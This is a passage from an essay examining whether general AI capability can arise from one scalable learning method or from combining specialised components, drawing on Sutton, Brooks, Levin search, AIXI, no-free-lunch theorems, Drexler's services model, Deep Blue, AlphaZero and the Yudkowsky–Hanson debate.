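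In each case, a general method won at one kind of task. Deep Blue relied on search, which people can apply to many problems, but it could only play chess. This history is good evidence about which methods to favor, but on its own it does not establish that such a method will produce a single program with general capability.

The argument seems to match some researchers' experience. New Savanna's *The compute theory of everything* (2026) quotes Samuel Albanie, who had spent months at Oxford designing specialised network structures for computer vision. In early 2021, a simple system trained with far more computing power beat his approach, which left him in shock. The blogger replies that computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because language models have a limited design that more power will not fix.

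Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had left out much of what these methods require. Brooks said that people still used their ingenuity, but in other parts of the work. His main example is the convolutional networks that label images. People designed the front end of these networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks says a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computing.

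Brooks also mentioned a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise a colour under different lighting. A larger set of labelled pictures could fix the network, but people would then have to put their knowledge into the labels. He added that the cost of training was putting AI out of reach of even large university departments, and that progress in chips was slowing. His "better lesson" is to count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

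Sutton's essay also mentions convolution, as one of the few ideas still built into modern vision networks. He and Brooks therefore agree that it is built in, but differ on how much that matters. Convolution contains no information about stop signs or cats and works for pictures of almost anything, so it is a poor example of knowledge that makes a system narrow. Labels are a better example for Brooks, because people have to produce new ones for each new task.

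Both have since returned to the argument. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton whether large language models fit the lesson. Sutton said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be one more instance of the lesson. Patel suggested that language models could be the starting point for that kind of learning. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but in practice it always had been. He also called the lesson an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

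In the same month, Brooks conceded in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that leaving as much as possible to learning had been critical to the success of speech and image recognition. For images, this had meant dropping built-in treatments of boundaries, shading and colour constancy. In 2019, however, he had given the lack of colour constancy as a reason why networks failed. But he held that people do essential work before learning begins. Speech systems, for example, typically boost the high frequencies that carry consonants, cut the sound into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. Engineers developed much of this processing for telephone networks by working out which parts of the signal a listener needs.

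Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, is more sceptical about language models. He writes that more training does not necessarily improve them but that "boxing things in does", by which he means limiting what they can say and do. He credits coding assistants with real progress, in what he calls a narrow field.

### Short programs that could learn anything

Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Theorists have taken both to their extreme, and the resulting procedures are completely general and can be written in a few lines.

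In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search for any problem whose answers a computer can check. It works in rounds:

1. In round i, take every program up to i bits long.
2. Run each program of length ℓ for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so that shorter programs get more time. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.
3. Check whatever the programs produce, and stop if one of the answers is right.
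4. Otherwise, go on to round i + 1.

If some program of length ℓ bits can produce the answer and check it in t steps, Levin's procedure will succeed within roughly 2^ℓ × t steps. The user does not have to know which program it is, or whether anyone has ever thought of it. For larger versions of the same problem, t grows but 2^ℓ stays the same, so the procedure is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. That constant can be enormous. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length of an ordinary sentence, it is about 10³⁰¹.

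AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, covers tasks in which an agent acts, observes what happens and receives rewards. It considers every program q that could be producing its observations so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length. A program three bits shorter than another therefore counts eight times as much. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do after any observation. AIXI follows the policy that maximises

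Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, π),

where R(q, π) is the total reward the agent would collect, up to some horizon, if q were the true description of its world. After each new observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. Some candidate programs never finish producing an observation, and because of the halting problem, no method can identify them all. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each one t steps. It can run on a computer, but each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps.

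The strong form of the narrow-tool argument assumes that no single program can be general, whatever machine runs it. Levin's procedure is a counterexample for problems with checkable answers if the machine is fast enough, but the speed required is impractical.

Suppose someone can run 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest AI training runs of 2025, and can test a candidate program with a single operation. They could test all 2⁸⁸, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶, strings of 88 bits, but not all the strings of 89 bits. Eighty-eight bits is 11 bytes, enough to store the text "hello world". A machine a million times more powerful would add log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits, which is two and a half more characters. The return is logarithmic, as in a chess search, but with a branching factor of 2.

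Assuming one operation per candidate is also far too generous. If each test takes a million steps, the original budget is enough to search only about 68 bits. The weights of a large language model (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) take up more than a terabyte by Brooks's count, or over 8 trillion bits. Blind search would never find these weights, but companies find them through training.

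### How training gets past the wall

Moravec's 1976 essay gives part of the explanation. He noted that the number of possibilities to examine when looking for the best assembly of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts. But designers can work in stages, perfecting small assemblies and then joining them. The effort then grows exponentially only with the size of each stage and roughly in proportion to the number of stages, apart from some overall planning.

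A combination lock with 11 dials of 256 positions has 2⁸⁸ combinations, the same number as before. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a thief may have to try all of them. If each dial clicks at its correct position, the thief can learn that one dial is right before the others are, and needs at most 11 × 256 = 2,816 tries.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, gets similar information from the error, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct one in the training data. At each step, the computer works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly.

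Suppose a network has a single weight w, whose correct value is 3, and its error is (w − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(w − 3). If each step subtracts a quarter of the slope from w, a weight that starts at 0 moves to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625. Each step halves the remaining distance to 3, which adds about one bit of accuracy. Twenty steps add 20 bits, and a blind search would have to try about a million candidates to reach the same accuracy.

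Real networks have a vast number of weights, and testing a small change to each one separately would take one run of the network per weight. Backpropagation instead finds the slope for every weight in one pass, working backwards from the error at the output using the chain rule of calculus. That pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network forwards. Brooks explains in his 2026 scorecard that the method needs units whose output changes smoothly. In the early networks, a unit's output jumped at a threshold, so a small change to a weight usually made no difference and gave no slope to follow.

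Gradient descent does not help when partial success does not reduce the error. In Bitcoin mining, for example, a miner cannot tell whether a wrong guess was close. Gradient descent also lacks the guarantees that make Levin search and AIXI attractive in theory. It can settle on a mediocre solution, or on one that fits the training examples but fails elsewhere.

Sutton argued the second point in the 2025 interview. He said gradient descent will find a solution to the problems it is trained on, but if there are several, nothing in the algorithm favours one that also works on new problems. When networks do generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. Patel objected that language models had gone from struggling with basic arithmetic to solving Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that there may be only one way to get such problems right, in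 which case finding it would not count as generalising. That is a very strict definition of generalising. A system that solves new problems has a wider range in the sense that matters here, whether or not its training could have led to a worse solution.

### Power needs a method that can use it

Each side of the 1976 exchange was partly right. McCarthy had good reason to doubt that existing ideas were enough. By Brooks's account, researchers worked out backpropagation between about 1970 and 1982, Kunihiko Fukushima published his convolutional network in English in 1979, and deep networks overtook other approaches to vision only after some 30 more years of slow progress. But those methods needed far more computing than a PDP-10 could supply, as Moravec would have expected. McCarthy's guess that the shortest path might include a million-fold increase in power looks better than either man's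 bolder claims. Nobody knows how much sooner researchers would have found these methods with faster machines to experiment on.

The computing-power position is therefore defensible only as the claim that more power helps methods that can use it. A million times more power lets blind search handle solutions only about 20 bits longer. The work of training a neural network grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of examples, so the same increase could allow a thousand times as many of each. How much better the resulting network would be has to be found by experiment, and it depends on having enough good data. Sutton himself says that language models scale with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet".

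The narrow-tool argument is hard to defend against this case because it assumes that a faster machine does not change the program. This is true of the training procedure, which follows the same few rules at any speed. But training produces a second program, the trained network, and a faster machine can produce a different, more capable network in the same amount of time.

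## The case that general capability comes from joining specialised components

One reply to the narrow-tool argument is a program that can learn. Another is to join many programs together, even if each one is narrow. The strong form of the argument holds only if neither approach can produce general capability.

### Switching and composing

The simplest way to join programs is to switch between them. A person with a PC can use a spreadsheet for accounts, a chess program for chess and a translation program for a letter from abroad. Each program is narrow, but the person and the PC together can do all three jobs. A combined system could switch by itself if it had a router, the part that decides which component handles each piece of a task.

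Switching between programs adds little generality, though. A system with 50 programs can do 50 jobs, and someone has to write another program before it can do a fifty-first. A faster machine does not increase the number of jobs the system can do, so the narrow-tool argument applies to the whole collection much as it applies to one spreadsheet.

Components are more useful when each does a subtask instead of a whole task. A saw, a drill and a screwdriver each do one part of building a wardrobe, and a joiner can also use them to make furniture that the toolmakers never thought of.

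Suppose a system has 50 components, and any of them can work on the output of any other. A chain of five can begin with any of the 50, continue with any of the 50, and so on, which gives

50⁵ = 312,500,000

possible chains. A fifty-first component raises the number to 51⁵, or about 345 million. Under switching, it would have added one job. Here it adds some 32.5 million chains.

Almost all of these chains are useless, such as one that draws a chart, feeds it to a speech recogniser and translates the result into Danish. If only two of the 50 components would help at each step of a particular task, then 2⁵ = 32 chains will complete it, or about one in 10 million. Much of the system's capability therefore depends on the router, which has to get every step right because an early mistake spoils the work that follows.

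Computing power can sometimes make up for a poor router. Trying all 312.5 million chains at one second each would take almost ten years, but a machine a thousand times faster could do it in under four days. The extra speed only helps if the computer can check whether a chain has worked, which is easy when the task is to unlock a file but hard when it is to produce a good business plan.

In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, proposed that the mind is made of many simple parts, which he called agents. One of his examples is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder only turns on other agents: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block and End decides whether the tower is high enough. Add relies in turn on agents that find a block, get it and put it in place. The agents at the lowest level do things so simple that they need no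 intelligence. Minsky thought the mind's power came from the great variety of its parts rather than from a single perfect principle.

The tower example shows how parts can together have a skill that none of them has alone. But Builder is still narrow, and Minsky had worked out its chain of agents in advance. A general system would also have to find the right chain for tasks nobody had planned for.

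### Tooby's iron law

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, thought the human brain had solved this problem. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), he proposed that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that intelligence will not simply appear when machines have enough transistors.

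Tooby therefore accepted the narrow-tool argument, but he still expected general systems. In his view, engineers should build them as evolution built people, by bundling many "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one domain and hopeless elsewhere. As the bundle grows, fewer kinds of problems defeat every program in it, though some always remain.

He gave three conditions that a bundle has to meet:

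- **Scope rules.** For each program and each combination of programs, the system needs to know on which problems it helps and on which it does harm. Fifty programs form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so nobody could write all these rules by hand.
- **Common formats.** Specialised programs often store information in their own ways. Fifty programs that exchange data directly would need up to 2,450 one-way translators. With a common format, 100 are enough, one into the format and one out of it for each program.
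- **Rules of pre-emption.** When two programs call for different actions, one has to give way. Tooby once got stuck halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, torn between a terror of falling and the need to reach safety.

A 2014 essay, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, gives a numerical example of how specialised components could combine badly. It scores an intelligence from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability and multiplies the three scores to get its power. A social specialist with scores of (100, 5, 5) and a spatial specialist with (5, 100, 5) each have a power of 2,500. If they combined perfectly, the result would be (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. If they instead interfered with each other and ended up at (21, 21, 5), the power would be 2,205, less than either had alone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why joining good components may not be enough.

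Tooby answers that evolution met the conditions by testing whole bundles of neural programs. Natural selection kept a program if the animal that had it, along with all its other programs, left more descendants. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), give another reason to expect specialised parts. Any set of data allows a practically endless number of inferences, so a completely general mechanism may have too many options to search. A specialised mechanism can avoid most of that search by having information about its problem built in.

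Theorists disagree about how far the brain works this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* explains that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought perception and language use specialised modules, but the central systems for forming beliefs and making practical decisions do not. Others think the mind is modular throughout. If Fodor is right, the brain is much weaker evidence for Tooby's argument, because its least modular systems do the most general work.

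### Is a master algorithm impossible?

Tooby did not prove that a master algorithm is impossible. The closest result in mathematics is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s. One version covers search and another covers learning from examples. In the learning version, as *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) puts it, all learning algorithms have any given level of error in the same number of possible situations. Averaged over all possible problems, weighted equally, no algorithm is better than any other at predicting cases it has not seen.

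Suppose a lamp is either on or off on each of three days, so there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. Two learners see the first two days and predict the third. One predicts that the third day will be the same as the second, and the other predicts the opposite. If the lamp was on for the first two days, two histories are still possible, on-on-on and on-on-off, and each learner is right in one of them. The same is true for the other three possible starts, so each learner is right in four of the eight histories.

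The result depends on giving all eight histories equal weight. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) applies this assumption to the colour of the sky. If people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, the assumption implies tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. The theorem is correct, but it describes a world where nobody could learn anything from experience.

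More generally, an algorithm's expected performance is

Σ P(f) × (performance on f),

where the sum is over all problems f, and P(f) is the probability of meeting each one. If P(f) is the same for every f, all algorithms get the same total. If some problems are more likely than others, an algorithm does well when it suits the likely ones. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that he never meant to recommend the equal weights as a description of the world.

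Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give a more precise condition for the search version of the no-free-lunch theorem. When all problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if shuffling the answers of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. On a temperature map, for example, neighbouring towns usually have similar values, and shuffling those values among the towns would produce an unrealistic map.

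Wolpert also warns that even though real problems are not all equally likely, this does not show that any particular algorithm suits them. Someone who claims that a single learner can be general needs evidence about the problems and about the learner.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Almost all possible data is close to incompressible. At most one string of bits in 524,288 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data is much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in image collections and in most of the data tables they tried, often to well below the size that random labels would need.

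Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether networks work on problems outside the field they were designed for. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per entry, and gave the images to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned patterns that held for new rows, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues also found that language models assign higher probability to simple sequences of numbers, even before training. Their explanation is that real problems in many fields tend to be simple, and that neural networks are biased towards simple answers.

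Wolpert has objected that earlier attempts of this kind just assume a world that favours simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues do better because they measured real datasets, although only ones that people had chosen to collect. That is probably acceptable for a claim about general capability, since the relevant tasks are ones that people care about.

The theorem also applies to Tooby's bundles. A bundle with a router takes in data and produces predictions, so it is itself a learning algorithm. Wolpert makes this point about a scientist who tests several algorithms on held-out data and uses the one that does best. On average over all possible problems, this scientist does no better than one who uses the algorithm that does worst. If the theorem ruled out a master algorithm, it would also rule out a general bundle and the human brain.

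So the theorem does not support Tooby's denial. A more modest version of his law could still be true, in which one learner can handle a wide range of real problems but handles many of them worse, or less efficiently, than a specialist.

### Content and expertise

The economist Robin Hanson also expects general capability to need many parts, but he bases this more on economics and the history of software than on the brain. *Debating Yudkowsky* summarises his side of a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one team could find an insight into thinking so powerful that its AI would soon outdo the rest of the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. He argued that most of the value in any field of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that "intelligence" covers such a wide range of tasks that it should be no exception.

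Hanson expects the broad abilities of future machines to come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with the overall architecture adding comparatively little. By content he means detailed knowledge about particular things. He cites the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who concluded from his program Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, because the more a system knows, the faster it can learn. Lenat then built CYC, which contained a great deal of knowledge. Hanson concedes that CYC still did not learn fast, and suggests that it may have had too little content or the wrong kind. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the same could be said of any large collection of knowledge that failed.

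Hanson's position overlaps with more than one camp. Like Moravec, he says that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. But he thinks general capability requires a large stock of detailed knowledge as well as computing power, and that no clever design removes the need for that knowledge. He and Yudkowsky later disagreed about what AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, implied for their dispute.

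In 2025 Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued that intelligence means doing "more with less", by using a few compact ideas to solve many different problems. Their example is the inverse square law, which applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. By this standard, "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" would not be intelligent.

Kilov's *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) replies that most human thinking would fail the same test. In experiments published by Gick and Holyoak in 1980, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down different roads. When the story appeared as part of a memory task, only 3 out of 15 people found the solution. In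 another experiment, everyone who was told to use the story as a hint found the solution.

Experts do not seem to be much more flexible. Kilov cites a study in which surgeons' years of practice and number of operations did not correlate with their scores on a surgical simulator. Chess experts playing blindfold lose track of the pieces when the moves are random. In another study, expert accountants had more trouble than novices applying a new tax law that replaced an old one. Kilov thinks experts appear flexible because they have seen so many situations and have a separate routine for each.

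He concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may turn out to be an "archipelago of experts", with millions of specialised modules and only weak connections between them. He argues that people who consider human experts intelligent despite their narrowness should, to be consistent, consider such a system intelligent too.

The appeal to consistency is reasonable, but the experiments do not show that specialised parts are all a general system needs. They show that skills transfer badly, but reveal much less about how people acquire them. Chollet's distinction between skill and learning applies here, because a surgeon could become an accountant in a few years, while a system of specialised components without an accounting module would need someone or something to add one.

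### Services that build services

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford University, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the system could add the missing part itself. He called his model comprehensive AI services. A service performs a limited task, such as translating a document. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new ones.

Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service is a tile that covers part of the space. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a group of tasks that no existing service can do.

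To match tasks with services, a system could represent each of them as a vector, a list of numbers learned so that similar things have similar lists. A common measure of how well two vectors a and b match is their cosine similarity,

a · b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the first number measures how much a job involves images and the second how much it involves language. Writing a caption for a photograph might be (1, 1). The system has three services:

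| Service | Vector | Similarity to the captioning task |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| Translation | (0, 1) | 0.71 |
| Picture description | (3, 4) | 0.99 |

The router sends the task to the picture-description service. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers, but the lookup is still fast. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor.

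Without the picture-description service, the best match would score only 0.71. The system could take this as a sign that no existing service fits the task well, and pass the task to a service that trains new services. The first caption would then be slow and take a lot of data and computing power, because the system would have to train a network. Later captions would take much less. If the training service also failed, the task could go to a broader service that uses more resources to look for new training methods or network designs. Drexler argues that a set of services that can keep extending itself like this already is general artificial intelligence, whether or not any single agent is in charge.

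This answers the objection to simple switching, because people no longer have to write every new application. Speed is also important, because a faster machine can train missing services sooner.

The difficulty is now the service that builds other services. The 2014 essay on the myth of general intelligence had already raised the worry that being able to write any specialised program might require a general understanding of problems. One commenter replied that the closest thing to a "general intelligence module" might be a module for acquiring skills, which would not be intelligent by itself but could generate specialised modules. In Chollet's terms, such a module would be the intelligent part of the system, and the services would be its skill programs. Drexler's model then looks more like a plan for using a general learner than an alternative to one.

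Drexler also noted that specialisation can develop inside one network. In a translation system from 2017, a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks chosen from thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. This supports his view that dividing labour is efficient, but it also makes it harder to distinguish one program from many. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge, though large language models have since made that much easier.

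Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a version that nobody designs as a whole. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, general capability may first appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone. They give the example of a financial report:

1. Agent A splits up the job and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings.
2. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
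3. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
4. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Tomašev and colleagues' main argument is economic. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for many specialised agents and for routers that direct work to them. Common communication standards make it easier for one agent to find and use another's skills, much as Tooby's common formats would. In their view, a patchwork AGI could develop gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better system for assigning tasks.

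These components, however, are much broader than spreadsheets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many of the agents could be copies of the same base model, with different tools and instructions. Such a network would show that joining fairly broad components makes them more capable, but it would be poor evidence that narrow ones can form a general system.

### Who directs the work?

Agent A in the financial example has to understand the request, divide it up, choose the other agents and judge what they send back. This raises a serious objection to the whole position. If a system can handle any task by passing it to the right components, its router must be able to work out what any task requires. The router would then already be general, so the components would not explain where the generality came from. If the router is narrow, the system can only do tasks that the router recognises. A second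 router could choose between several narrow ones, but the same problem would arise for that router and for any router added above it.

Fodor raised a similar objection, the input problem, to the idea that the mind consists entirely of modules. He argued that a module can do its job only if something that is not a module has prepared its input. *On the input problem for massive modularity* (2004) argues that a fully modular mind involves no contradiction in principle. It grants that Fodor identified a real empirical problem, but holds that non-modular theories face it too.

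Barrett and Kurzban's account suggests one way to do without a router. A component may have access to a great deal of information but respond only to information in a certain form. A system for judging how many objects are present, for example, accepts only input that an earlier process has divided into separate objects. Every component could monitor a shared stream of information and activate when input in the right form appeared. This could determine which component handles a well-prepared input, but it does not explain how a vague request, such as "find out why sales are falling", gets into a form that the components can use.

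Drexler replies that managing a task takes different knowledge from doing it. Someone who runs a chemical plant has to coordinate chemists, engineers, accountants and sales staff, but needs only a small part of what each of them knows. This is true, and it makes the router's job much easier than mastering every task. But the plant manager still has to know roughly what each specialist does and notice when a problem belongs to none of them. Similarly, a router's knowledge has to be broad, though it can be shallow. Matching vectors doesn't remove that requirement, because the network that produces the vectors has to place unfamiliar tasks correctly.

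Markets can coordinate work without anyone understanding all of it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could buy skills from one another, with prices reflecting scarcity and demand. An agent that needed a translation would not have to know how the translator worked or who supplied its dictionary. They think a patchwork AGI might therefore emerge even without a central orchestrator.

A market still needs buyers who know what to ask for and can tell good work from bad. In human markets the buyers and sellers are people, who already have general abilities, so the success of those markets is weak evidence about what narrow programs could do by trading. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for human participants, though they accept that such a hybrid would count as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the people do narrow jobs while the agents set the objectives. If people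 instead set the goals and judge the results, the market will work better, but much of its generality will come from them.

Evolution is a better counterexample to the regress, because it involved no understanding of the tasks that brains came to perform. Different bundles of components arose, and the ones that worked survived. Trial and error can therefore produce a general system without a general designer. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and it had to produce the brain's way of directing its parts as well as the parts themselves. Engineers could do the same by training a router on a very wide range of tasks and rewarding good results. This would take a great deal of computing power, and if it worked, the router would be a broad learned program of the kind that the computing-power position predicts.

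## Can one program be general? From game-playing machines to language models

Researchers can test whether a single program, such as a broadly trained router, can be general. Game-playing machines provide some evidence for each side, and language models provide much more.

### Deep Blue

Few machines have been as fast and as narrow as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999), written by the engineer who designed the chips, describes 480 of them working under 30 ordinary processors. Each chip examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer needed up to 40,000 instructions to process one position the same way, so a single chip matched a machine running up to 100 billion instructions a second. The whole system could in theory examine a billion positions a second, and it sustained 200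 million.

In a search 12 levels deep, one processor handled the first four levels, all 30 processors shared the next four, and the chips handled the last four. Every four levels multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, which gives an effective branching factor of 5.6, close to the 6 in the earlier worked example. Hsu thought IBM could build a machine over a hundred times faster just by adding processors. By the same formula, a hundredfold speed-up would have let the machine search about 2.7 levels deeper.

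Much of Deep Blue's strength came from an algorithm called alpha-beta pruning. If a move loses the queen, the program needs to find only one reply that captures the queen and can skip the rest. This lets a program search roughly twice as deep in the same time. Deep Blue searched about 40 billion positions per move, and Hsu estimates that pruning makes a search of that size up to 40 billion times faster, provided the program tends to look at the best moves first.

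Deep Blue had already played Kasparov in 1996 and lost. The two were level after four games, but by then Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu concluded that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice". For the rematch, his team put as much chess knowledge as possible on the chips and made speed the second priority. They also made the weight given to each feature of a position adjustable, and they changed those weights between games. More work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but they spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

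Deep Blue was useless for anything but chess because most of its chip design was specific to chess. One part of each chip generated legal moves, another watched for repeated positions, and another scored positions by features that matter in chess. Only the part that controlled the search would have made sense in a different game. Alpha-beta pruning works for many two-player games, but people had to write a new program or build a new chip for each one. Deep Blue is therefore a good example of the narrow-tool argument. It doesn't show that every program must be narrow, because its designers were trying to win one match and had no reason to make it general.

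### AlphaZero

Twenty years later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, removed most of the chess knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone.

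AlphaZero uses a neural network that takes a board position and gives two outputs. One is a probability p for each possible move. The other is a value v between −1 and 1, its estimate of how the game will end. Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has seldom tried.
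2. It records the share of the search, π, that went to each move.
3. When the game ends, it records the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. It adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent and plays again with the new network.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the error it reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Suppose the network rates a position at v = 0.4 and the player goes on to lose, which counts as −1. The first part of the error is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. An estimate of −0.8 would have reduced it to 0.04. Suppose also that the search spent 80% of its effort on one move and 20% on another, while the network gave each a probability of 0.5. The second part is then 0.69, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched the search. The network thus learns to predict immediately what the search took many steps to find, which improves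 the next search.

Nothing in this formula refers to chess. Silver and colleagues used the same procedure, network design and almost all the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. The design suited Go best, because Go's rules are the same everywhere on the board, whereas a pawn's moves depend on its rank. AlphaGo Zero had used Go's symmetry to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi lack that symmetry. It still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in the journal version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

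In that version, from December 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 champion chess program. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish examined 60 million. (The 2017 paper gave 80,000 and 70 million.) AlphaZero also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. DeepMind (2018) reports further wins against the newest development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings.

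AlphaZero still needed a lot of computing power. Running a neural network takes far more arithmetic than scoring a position by hand-written rules, and AlphaZero played on four chips built for neural networks. Training it for chess took about nine hours with 5,000 such chips generating games, or about 45,000 chip-hours. AlphaZero needed to examine fewer positions per move largely because it had done so much computing beforehand.

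DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. People also had to supply the rules and a way of representing the board and the moves. In Chollet's terms, the training procedure was the intelligent system and each finished network was a skill program. Considered alone, the finished networks were three narrow tools, but the procedure could produce a fourth, and a faster machine would shorten the training. Unlike Deep Blue's engineers, nobody would have to learn the game first. The procedure still worked only for games with known rules, a clear result and a position that both players can see in full.

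### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero was already enough to restart an old argument. In October 2017, Yudkowsky claimed it as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. His post, MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), takes its title from "foom", the debaters' word for one AI suddenly outdoing the rest of the world. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked.)

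Yudkowsky argued that on Hanson's view, no single laboratory should be able to pull far ahead, because adapting AI to a new field should require many components that a whole market develops. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. He thought that if others could not build it, either Google had chips they could not get or DeepMind was unusually good at using published ideas. He also stressed how quickly the program had improved, and took its success without learning from human games as a sign that humanity's accumulated skill at Go was not worth much.

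Hanson replied that computer science had produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and he thought that having N + 1 of them instead of N was very little evidence about whether a few would ever be enough. In his experience of software, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complications.

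He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad. The human brain is arguably one such system, and artificial ones would provide more evidence once they existed. Until then, researchers could look at how complex the broadest available systems were, even if those fell well short of human ability. He agreed that neither view could easily be proved wrong.

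Hanson was right that a program for Go could not settle the matter, since Go is one task. Yudkowsky's point was stronger as evidence about method, because a simpler program had replaced a more complicated one and played better, and within two months the same approach had worked for chess and shogi. This should probably have changed Hanson's view a little more than it did.

Language models are much closer to the systems he wanted to examine, and they provide some evidence for each man's view. Their designs are simple compared with the range of things they do, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But they also contain a huge amount of learned detail, as Hanson expected of any broad system, and they get most of it from text in which people recorded their accumulated skills. Language models therefore look simple if we count only the short program that trains them, but not if we include the terabyte of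 learned numbers, or weights, that it produces.

### One objective, many skills

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training error for a text of T tokens is

−(1/T) Σ log p(actual next token, given all the earlier ones).

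The actual next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the average over a very large collection of text, which is the only objective in basic training.

This sounds like one narrow task, and in a sense it is. Its breadth comes from the text. Consider what it takes to predict the next word well in each of these cases:

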